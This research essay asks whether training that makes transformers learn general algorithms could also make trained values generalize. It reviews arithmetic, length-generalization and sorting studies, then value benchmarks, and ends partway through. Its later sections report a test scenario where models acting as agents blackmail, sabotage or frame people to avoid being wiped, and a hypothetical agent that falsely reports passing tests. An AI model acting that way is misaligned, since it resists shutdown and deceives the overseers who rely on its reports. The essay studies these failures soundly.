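# Training methods that produce general algorithms, and whether they can produce general values

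## General algorithms, shortcuts, and the same question about values

A neural network learns a task from examples, and it can usually get them right in more than one way. It may learn a general algorithm, which is a procedure that gives right answers on all inputs of the task, including kinds absent from its training data. Or it may learn heuristics, which are shortcuts that work on some inputs, usually those resembling the training data. Researchers working on arithmetic and other small tasks have found changes to training that favour the algorithm. Developers of AI systems face what looks like the same problem with values. They train a model to be honest in some situations and need it to be honest in others that they never thought of. It is an open question whether similar changes to training would work for honesty.

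### What training changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from one position in the sequence to another, so that the list at the end of "226 − 68 =" holds information about both numbers. The MLP then transforms the list at each position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, becomes active when the list contains a particular pattern, and then adds something to the list. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a longer text, it picks a token, appends it and runs again.

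The layers' computation depends on the weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a program measures how far the model's output was from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples. Any procedure for addition or rule about honesty that ends up in the weights comes from a very long run of these small corrections, not from someone writing it in.

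Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, and it gets most of its knowledge this way, including basic arithmetic. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as conversations in which an assistant gives truthful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions instead of imitating text. Human raters, another model, or an automatic check score these outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers rely heavily on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to shape a model's values, but they train on few situations compared with those in which people will later use the model.

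### Two ways to add

Schoolchildren learn to add column by column from the right, carrying a one whenever a column reaches ten. This short rule works for numbers of any length. But a person can solve 36 + 59 with less work by combining two shortcuts. The answer must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does, and it must be in the nineties, because it is close to 36 + 60, so it is 95. On two-digit problems, a person who uses these shortcuts could be as accurate as a person who carries. On ten-digit problems, the shortcuts give only a rough size and the last digit, not the digits in between.

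Test scores on familiar problems will not show whether a model uses a general algorithm or shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, note that a model can score 95% on a benchmark while relying extensively on shortcuts. Writing out the mathematics of the network doesn't help either, since the same description applies whether the model uses a robust procedure or a fragile heuristic. To tell which one it uses, researchers have to work out what the parts of the network do.

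### What researchers found inside the models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study that later work keeps returning to, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. By repeating this for each component, they found a circuit, a subset of the network that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

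Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types that a person could recognise. One neuron becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. The model answers 158 because many of these small increases in probability overlap at that number. They called the whole a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorization.

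They then tested the claim by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it dropped more on problems the heuristic covered than on others. The loss was partial, as expected if each problem draws on several unrelated heuristics. Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training showed no sign of another mechanism. The model relied on heuristics at 23,000 steps, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and still did at 143,000. So in this model, at least, more of the same training did not replace the heuristics with an algorithm.

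The result is limited because the models process every number in the study as a single token (in Llama3-8B, numbers up to 1,000). Carrying requires separate digits, so the study had little chance of finding the schoolbook method. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for models that process digits one at a time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in the later paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on numbers up to 99 and proposed that the models do follow an algorithm. Each number has a position on a straight line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together make a kind of helix. On a circle of period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, so adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*, like moving a clock hand forward. The same rule applies to every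 pair of numbers, but it is not reliable in every model. GPT-J, which they analysed most closely, got only 80.5% of the problems right.

The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into clusters, one for each period. Each neuron looks like a heuristic about remainders, but the neurons in a cluster together form a vector that points to the right place on the circle. Without these 28 neurons, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

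Other studies have found the same kind of reuse. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 models the same sums as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and found a common core of heuristic neurons behind all three. Sometimes a model solved a sum in one format and failed it in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of such failures in addition and subtraction. The machinery for the right answer was there, and the unfamiliar wording had not set it going properly. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku found the two shortcuts described above for 36 + 59, a rough-size path and a last-digit path. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in tables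 of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding gives the year of publication (36 and 1959 give 1995). (Asked how it got 95, Haiku described carrying the one. A model's account of its own method is weak evidence about the method.)

Where models do carry, they seem to do it noisily. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and proposed that it tracks the carry as a continuous quantity. A value of 1.51 correctly rounds down to a carry of 1, but a little noise can push 1.98 up to 2, which makes the digit one too high. The errors of larger models fit this idea. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two long numbers and give only the answer. Most of the wrong answers came either from misaligning the two numbers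 or from a wrong carry where a column summed to exactly 9 or 10. These two mistakes explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They look more like a procedure carried out unreliably than the lack of one.

No single explanation fits every model. In *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), intervening only on the circular features recovered 84% of the full effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B but 23% in Gemma4-12B.

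So a strict division between algorithms and shortcuts has not fit the evidence well. Queloz and Beckmann describe language models as collections of parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability, and the arithmetic results support this. A mechanism can also be general in one respect and narrow in another. Llama uses the same neurons to add in problems about months and in Python code, yet *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence that models good at ordinary addition do badly when the problem uses unfamiliar symbols. It is therefore safest to use "general" to describe the range of inputs a model gets right. A big enough bag of heuristics could get every input right on a small task, which an algorithm that makes a mistake on every tenth carry would not.

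### The same distinction for values

The same distinction applies to honesty as to addition. A developer might fine-tune two copies of a model on chats in which the assistant answers users truthfully, and both copies might become truthful in chats. A company then uses each copy as an agent, meaning that the model carries out a long task with software tools, and half of the tests on its code fail. One copy reports the failures. Its honesty is a general value, a disposition that guides behaviour wherever it is relevant and responds only to morally relevant features of the situation. The other copy writes "all tests passed" because it learned a context-bound rule, a trained behaviour that depends on irrelevant features of the training situations, such as chat format or topic. The developer can't tell the two copies apart by testing them only in chats.

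A general value need not produce the same behaviour everywhere. An honest person can write a liar's dialogue for a novel, bluff at poker and keep quiet about a surprise party, and will still refuse to tell a client that a cracked bridge is sound. These cases differ in ways that bear on honesty, chiefly in whether anyone ends up with a false belief they had not agreed to risk. A model that tracks such differences is sensitive to context, and its honesty is still general. Its honesty would not be general if it lapsed because the same question was asked in French or inside a spreadsheet. Similarly, a general algorithm for addition carries for 9 + 1 but not for 8 + 1, and ignores the typeface.

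There is some evidence of partial generality here too. The Transformer Circuits Thread analysis of Haiku examined how the model refuses harmful requests. It found that components for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into broader components for many kinds of harmful requests. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the model learns the separate categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them. The broader components respond to many topics, but they typically become active in transcripts of a human talking to an assistant. That may only be because harmful requests occur there, but we would also expect it if a disposition had generalized across topics and stayed tied to the chat format.

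One weakness of the comparison is that calling a value general requires a moral judgement, while calling an algorithm general does not. Everyone agrees on what 226 − 68 is, but people disagree about which features of a situation matter morally.

### Sixty-four ways to fit the same data

The underlying difficulty is underspecification, in which many behaviours fit the training data equally well and differ only on new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with similar error on data like the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions out of distribution, meaning on inputs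 that differ in kind from the training data.

A small example shows how quickly the number grows. Suppose we describe each situation by three yes-or-no features: whether the model is chatting or working as an agent, whether the topic is everyday or technical, and whether the truth is welcome or unwelcome. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of situation. If training covers two of them, everyday chats and technical chats where the truth is welcome, and the model learns to be honest in both, it may be honest or not in each of the other six. That leaves 2⁶ = 64 patterns of behaviour that fit the training data perfectly. Holding back some of the data for a final test, as developers routinely do, doesn't rule out any of them, because the held-back examples come from the same two kinds of situation.

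Most of the 64 patterns are contrived, and a network has no particular reason to find them, so we can't conclude that the model has a 1 in 64 chance of being honest everywhere. Only three patterns depend on at most one of the features: always honest, honest only in chat, and honest only when the truth is welcome. Training included both topics, which already excludes a rule based on topic alone. The model probably learns a simple pattern like these, but the data can't determine which one. That must depend on something else, whether the network's architecture, the method of adjusting the weights, the order of the examples, or what the network learned in pretraining. Researchers call the resulting tendency towards some solutions over others an inductive bias.

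A developer can influence which pattern a model learns in two ways. The first is to add data. Adding one more kind of situation, in which an agent reports unwelcome news about an everyday task, cuts the 64 patterns to 32 and eliminates both of the simple alternatives to "always honest". But real situations differ in far more than three features, and no dataset covers all the combinations. The second way is to change the inductive bias, so that training tends to arrive at the general pattern among those that still fit the data.

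Researchers have tried five interventions for arithmetic and similar tasks that work in one or both of these ways. The question is whether each intervention has a counterpart that makes a trained value hold in new situations. Without one, the model might instead learn separate rules that fit only the situations it was trained on.

- Positional encodings are the information a transformer receives about where each token stands in the sequence. Changing them can help a model add numbers longer than any it trained on. The candidate counterpart is to train a model to ignore context that has no bearing on the value.
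- Weight decay is a training penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. Researchers have studied it closely in connection with grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training data to getting unseen data right, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has carried the word over in the phrase "grokking values". For values, the matter turns on whether one broad trait costs a network less than many narrow ones.
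- More diverse data has the most direct counterpart, which is to vary the situations in which a model practises the value.
- A curriculum is a deliberate order of training material, such as short sums before long ones. With values, a developer might teach principles first and behaviour afterwards.
- A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Its counterpart is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour.

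## Which algorithms transformers learn in general form

Length generalization, the ability to solve problems longer than any in the training data, has become the standard test of whether a network has learned an algorithm. For example, a researcher can train a model on sums of up to ten digits and test it on sums of twenty. Column addition still works on the longer sums, but shortcuts that depend on the lengths in the training data fail. The test is convenient because a short script can generate any number of problems with undisputed answers, and each extra digit takes the model further from its training data.

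The test also suits transformers because the same weights process inputs of every length, and nothing else in the network is specific to one length, apart from the positional encodings. The trained weights therefore amount to a procedure for inputs of any length, even though they were trained only on short ones.

Larger models do not reliably generalize better to longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit sums, and none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits, however, gave some success at 60. Models trained on lengths up to 50 have worked at 150, and others have gone from 40 to 500, but accuracy has always fallen at some greater length.

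### Short programs for a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks pass the test. In one of their tasks, counting, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5. A small transformer trained from scratch on sequences of up to 50 numbers could count almost perfectly through sequences of 100. A simple rule that doesn't depend on the length of the sequence is enough for this: look at the last number written, stop if it equals the upper limit, and otherwise add one.

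Zhou and colleagues argued that transformers find this rule because it is a short program in a language that fits their architecture. They started from RASP, a language in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A RASP program can change each token separately, as an MLP does. It can also select the earlier positions that meet some condition and combine their contents, as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

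"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" defines RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"), a stricter version of the programming language RASP. Numbers have to stay small, and a program can only check which of two token positions comes first or step to the next or previous one. It can't, for example, halve a position to find the middle of the input. A network might learn to do that for inputs of up to 20 tokens, but the method it learned would probably fail at 50.

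The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably length-generalize on a task if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, it must be able to do so with a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture is based on a toy model in which the transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the model, did not claim that trained networks actually contain such programs.

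Diverse training data matters even for easy tasks. When every counting sequence in training had the same length, the model did not generalize at all, presumably because a rule that relied on that length fit the data equally well.

### Copying, parity and addition

Copying a string of distinct tokens, such as "a c d b", meets the conditions. To choose the next token, the model finds the token it has just written in the original and copies the one after it. Transformers learn this operation readily, and models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. The method fails if the string contains only a's and b's, because the last token written appears in many places in the original. The model would instead have to compute its current position, say 17, and copy the token at position 17 of the original. RASP-L rules out that kind of arithmetic on positions, and the models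 failed on longer strings.

Parity is the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The natural method is to read through the string, switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1, but this takes as many steps as there are tokens, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It could instead add up all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even, but what it learns about small totals may not apply to larger ones.

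Addition, as people normally write it, is hard for two reasons. A carry can run from the last column to the first, as in 381 + 619 = 1000, so the model has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit of the answer. It also has to find the digits that belong to the same column, which again takes arithmetic on positions. Bie and colleagues found the corresponding errors, wrong carries and misaligned columns, in much larger models. On both parity and addition, Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy no better than chance once the inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

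They then changed the format by putting a letter before each digit to mark its column, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7", and having the model write the answer backwards, as "b1 a9". The letters let the model match up columns in much the same way as it copies distinct tokens. Because the model writes backwards, each carry depends on the column it has just finished. Most models made no mistakes on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries once training included sums of more than 40 digits.

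When the answer was written in the normal order, models with the letters could add random numbers, where carries are short, but failed on long carries. Zhou and colleagues then made long carries as common in training as short ones, and models generalized in the normal order too. Models also learned parity when they wrote down a running tally, which shortens the program needed at each step.

These models were all learning the same arithmetic, but whether they learned it in general form depended on how the problems were written and which cases the training data included. So we can't say that a subject is learnable in general form without specifying the format and the training cases, and there is no reason to expect honesty to be different.

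### How long the training inputs must be

RASP-L was never fully formal, so nobody could prove that a task had no program in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) replaced it with an extended version of C-RASP, a language built around counting. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, it can recognise balanced brackets nested up to four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones never goes below 0 or above 4, and ends at 0.

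Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. The learner is given the right answer for every input up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that reproduces those answers, where simplicity depends on factors such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be chosen. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so training on all inputs up to a large enough length rules out every wrong algorithm.

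They also proved that parity has no C-RASP program, and that the transformers in their theory can't copy arbitrary strings or do addition. Copying *N* arbitrary tokens requires an amount of information proportional to *N*. But in these transformers, the second half of a 2*N*-token input can use only about log *N* bits of information about the first half, because attention passes on summaries such as totals.

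Experiments supported the theory. Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. The models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exist. One of those four required the model to determine whether the last symbol in a string, ignoring any e's, is a b. A person would find that trivial, so human intuitions about what is simple are a poor guide to which tasks transformers will generalize on. C-RASP has since become the standard tool for such questions, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), though its guarantees still rest on idealized learners.

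*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first estimates of how long training inputs must be for a transformer to generalize to longer ones. Suppose two one-layer transformers agree on all short inputs. For any long input, we can build a short one with nearly the same proportions of each token. If each model's output depends mainly on those proportions, each will give about the same answer to both inputs, so the two models must nearly agree on the long one too. The training length needed grows with the size of the weights, the number of different tokens and the accuracy required. In the paper's experiments, the error levelled off as the test inputs got longer, at a lower level when the training inputs had been longer.

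Izzo and colleagues reported a similar result for a restricted kind of two-layer transformer. But Yang and colleagues proved that for C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length, even with two layers. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, by comparing them on all inputs up to that length. That is impossible because a C-RASP program can encode the question of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can answer that for every equation.

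Real computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits. For transformers that round this way throughout, Yang and colleagues did find a bound, but it is exponential in the size of the model, and they showed that it can't be much improved. The rule "say yes if the string has at least a million a's" takes only a few symbols to write down, but it gives the same answers as "always say no" on every string of fewer than a million tokens. Values have the same problem. "Be honest unless more than a million dollars is at stake" is also a short rule, and it requires the same behavior as honesty in every training situation with less at stake.

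These are worst cases, and models often generalize from quite short inputs. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain when this happens, starting with an unexpected failure on parity. C-RASP can express parity after all if the number of 1s in the string is capped, because it can list the allowed totals (0, 2, 4 and so on). Models should therefore generalize on capped parity, but they fail even with a cap of about 50.

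Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the length of the program. The list grows in proportion to the cap, and the number of training examples needed may grow exponentially with the length of the program. By contrast, the program for "more than *k* 1s" grows only with the number of digits in *k*. The same four-layer transformer checked thresholds almost perfectly but failed at capped parity for moderate caps.

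Their proof uses compression, such as writing a million a's in a row as "a, a million times". If two programs of the kinds they studied differ, they differ on some string that compresses well in this way. This lowered the known upper limit on the number of examples needed from doubly exponential to exponential. An upper limit doesn't prove that capped parity needs that many examples. But it suggests that a long list of special cases, like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, can cover a whole task and still be hard to learn.

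A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between more examples and longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied this trade-off for transformers with rounding and no positional encodings. In their theory, each task has a threshold example length. Below it, no number of examples guarantees generalization, because some wrong rules give the correct answer on every example that short. Just above it, examples that would expose a wrong rule exist but may be very rare.

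If strings have two possible symbols and the threshold is 10, then in the worst case the theory allows, only one random string in 1,024 is informative at length 10, but at least half are at length 20. Doubling the length can then help as much as using 500 times as many examples. In experiments on three families of tasks, tested at five times the training length, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The theory can't yet give realistic numbers for a particular model, and like the rest of this work, it analyzes an idealized learner instead of actual training.

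### Two ways to sort a list

Actual training can go differently. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, in most experiments between 1 and 256. The models had no positional encodings and one attention head (an independent attention calculation) per layer. They output the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they had to find the next larger number in the original list. Each model trained on roughly 250 million lists, all of length 16, and every model reached 100% accuracy at that length.

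The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the attention in the second layer, some models still sorted perfectly, and the rest got almost no list right. One layer is enough for sorting, so the first group, which the paper calls single-stage, had left the second layer's attention unused. The others, called two-stage, relied on both layers. On longer lists, up to 256 numbers, only the two-stage models stayed almost perfect.

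Single-stage models fail on long lists because of the small gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list, not because of the length itself. If we draw *K* different numbers between 1 and *N*, the average gap is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With numbers up to 256, that is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 has to contain every number, so every gap is exactly 1. Small gaps are therefore common in long lists but rare in short ones, and they were almost absent from the models' training data. The models can't reliably sort even a list of 16 if it is a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116.

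In a single-stage model, attention spreads over several candidates for the next number, 3.6 on average in lists of 16, and the later parts of the network must select the right one. At eight times the training length, there are 8.7 candidates, all close together. In two-stage models, the first layer's attention has only 3.1 candidates at that length.

In the two-stage models, the first layer seems to handle mostly small gaps and the second layer mostly large ones. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second layer's attention, most of these models still found the next number whenever the gap was 1. When they forced the second layer's attention onto a number of their choice, the model nearly always answered with that number. Doing the same to the first layer's direct path to the output worked less well as the gaps grew.

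At medium gaps, the first layer appears to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, so the second layer can search between the current number and that limit. The second layer's attention lands on the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this explanation by redirecting the first layer's attention to different numbers, and the second layer's attention usually fell between the current number and the new target.

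They could also control which solution a model learned. When both layers' starting weights were drawn at the same scale, 26% of models learned the two-stage solution. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. This is plausibly because the layer with larger weights starts learning sooner, and if the first layer solves the task alone, training doesn't make the second useful. Harder problems, with a wider range of numbers, also favoured the two-stage solution, while networks with more room to represent each number favoured the single-stage one.

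The failure may occur only in small networks. When each layer had two attention heads, all the models generalized to longer lists, even those that did not use the second layer's attention. Four-layer models with one head per layer generalized if they used two or more layers, but not if they used only the first. Larger language models have many heads in every layer, and nobody yet knows whether their starting weights also determine which solution they learn.

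### Simplicity and training accuracy as predictors

Whether solutions that used less of the network generalized better depended on the task. On sorting, they generalized worse, which does not fit the common view that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and that these generalize better. But when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models, which used less of the network, did better on long lists. The two-stage models handled repeated numbers better, but this did not make up for their trouble with lists where many numbers were close to the minimum, which become more common as lists grow. In a third task, making change by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, the models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, though less consistently than in sorting.

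The pattern reverses between finding the minimum and sorting, even though finding the minimum is the first step of sorting. In both tasks, what mattered was whether a solution's weak spot became more common in longer lists, which the number of layers it used did not determine.

A defender of simplicity can reply that the number of layers is the wrong measure of it. Zhou and colleagues wrote a one-line RASP-L program that sorts lists of any length, so the single-stage models can't have learned the simplest correct method. Another of their experiments shows that the choice of measure matters. They trained a transformer to say whether all of 20 bits were 1, using data in which the last five bits were always 1. By a standard mathematical measure, the simplest rule that fits this data ignores those five bits. But a transformer can more easily look for a 0 anywhere than only in the first 15 places,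 and the trained model always answered correctly when a 0 appeared among the last five.

This reply saves the idea that simplicity matters, but it makes simplicity less useful for prediction, since we would need to know the right measure before training. Even the right measure would not be enough, because Gatmiry and colleagues got two different solutions from the same architecture and data, and at most one of them can have been the simplest. Values are even harder to predict, because a researcher can write a sorting program in RASP-L and count its lines, but there is no similar way to measure how simple "do not deceive people" is.

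Training accuracy was 100% for both sorting solutions, so it could not distinguish them. Holding back more random lists of 16 would not have helped, because the lists that expose the difference are too rare to turn up. For models trained on lists of 32, the difference appeared on runs of consecutive numbers, which a random draw produces about once in 10³⁹ tries. The two-stage models made no mistakes on these lists, while the single-stage models chose the right next number only 89% of the time. Someone who suspected that small gaps between numbers were a problem could have written one of these lists by hand and found the failure without testing longer lists.

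Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so the effect of starting weights may not carry over to values. But a trained value could easily fail in situations that are rare in training and common in use. For example, an assistant answering short questions seldom has much to gain from a false report, while an agent whose code keeps failing its tests often may. Researchers studying sorting can lengthen the lists until small gaps between numbers are common, but situations that test honesty have no single feature that researchers can obviously increase in the same way.

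## How researchers measure whether trained values generalize

Researchers who test values have no measure like length to increase, so they have to design how the new situations differ from the familiar ones. They have built cases that separate a value from a trivial feature that accompanied it in training. They have also tested how models trained mostly in conversation behave as agents, and trained models on one narrow kind of behaviour to see what else changed. In some of these experiments, the trained behaviour appeared mainly in situations close to those in training, and in others it spread much further than the training data would suggest.

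### Separating a value from a surface feature

Suppose a user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors work in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the user wants explanations, or that the user wants family doctors. The past choices fit both conclusions equally well. The two conclusions predict different choices only when the user has to choose between a specialist who explains things and a family doctor who doesn't.

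Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built thousands of test cases for *Deep Value Benchmark*. In a typical case, the model reads a list of a user's choices between AI tools. The user always chooses a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the styles, so that the harm-avoiding tool is informal and the fair one is formal, and the model has to predict which the user would choose. Its score is the share of questions on which its prediction matches the user's earlier preference in values rather than in style, so random guessing would score 50%.

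Six of the 11 values are moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and making up for past wrongs. The other five, such as tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. GPT-4o generated 38 pairs of opposite surface features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues kept 20, using crowdworkers' ratings of whether each pair was shallow, whether most people would be neutral about it, and how widely it applied. They combined values and features into 400 sets across eight fields, such as healthcare and finance, and gave the models up to 40 examples before each question.

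The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below 50%. With the standard prompt, scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1-mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Longer lists of examples made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because each extra example fits both explanations equally well. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning.

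A model that follows the surface feature has not necessarily made a mistake. Somebody who picks the formal option 40 times in a row may well like formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable. Following the surface feature is harder to defend when the prompt says to go by the deeper value, but when they added that instruction, the average rose only to 33%. The models could recognise the values when the prompt named them, so they seem to have trouble working out which value explains a series of choices. In similar checks, people matched options to their values and features with 98% accuracy, but these checks also named the values. Nobody gave people the benchmark's own task, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%.

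The benchmark also doesn't directly test whether trained values generalize. All the examples are in the prompt, so they don't change the model's weights, and the model is inferring the user's values rather than acting on its own. A model could wrongly infer that a user cares about formal language and still be honest itself. The benchmark measures an inductive bias, acquired in earlier training, towards the more obvious feature. If fine-tuning has the same bias, a model whose training examples of honesty all come from polite chats might learn to be polite instead of honest. Ashkinaze and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, and all nine of their models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

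### From conversation to action

The agentic misalignment evaluation tests how a model behaves in fictional dilemmas where, acting as an agent, it can blackmail, sabotage or leak information to reach a goal. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) and found harmful behaviour in models from several developers.

In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and is told to serve American interests. From the emails it learns that the company's new leadership has approved wiping it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model has a reason to try it and a tool for sending email. In other scenarios it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers run each scenario many times and count how often the model takes the harmful option. Claude Sonnet 4 did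 so in 22% of runs, averaged over blackmail, sabotage and framing.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in Anthropic's alignment training. At the time of Claude 4, the great majority of the alignment data consisted of ordinary chats with no examples of tool use. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents. The researchers also considered whether the alignment training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or whether the behaviour might have carried over from training on other tasks, such as coding.

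The main evidence that the existing training did not teach models to blackmail is that better alignment data reduced the harmful behaviour, and so did further reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of the improved data. If the existing training had caused the behaviour, more of it should have made the behaviour worse. This is good evidence against the idea that alignment training caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence against the idea that coding and similar tasks did, because the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only situations chosen to teach harmlessness.

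The result resembles the earlier example of the model that was truthful in chats but misreported its tests as an agent, though here the difference between chat and agent behavior is less sharp. Sonnet 4 avoided the harmful option in most runs, so some of what it had learned in chats carried over.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where alignment training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story usually would. They tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still sabotaged the research quite often as Claude.

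A model's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this part of the model's good behaviour depended on context. An agent's actions take effect whichever character the model is playing, so the finding matters even if the model is only writing a villain's part, as an honest novelist might. It also matters outside the laboratory, because companies routinely give their AI assistants names of their own.

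Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in what models report about their beliefs. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, then asked open-ended questions about what Claude thinks and about what "you" think. The answers to the two kinds of question differed, even when the training included high-quality examples of an assistant answering in line with the constitution. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character called Claude. The gap is weaker evidence than the sabotage because models' descriptions of themselves are often unreliable, as Haiku's account of its own addition was.

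A low score on these dilemmas is informative only if the developer has not trained on similar ones. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas with the same structure, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. In experiments with the same kind of training, scores on the dilemmas improved without a matching improvement on separate automated audits, in which another model looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. (Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked nothing like the test.)

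### When narrow training spreads

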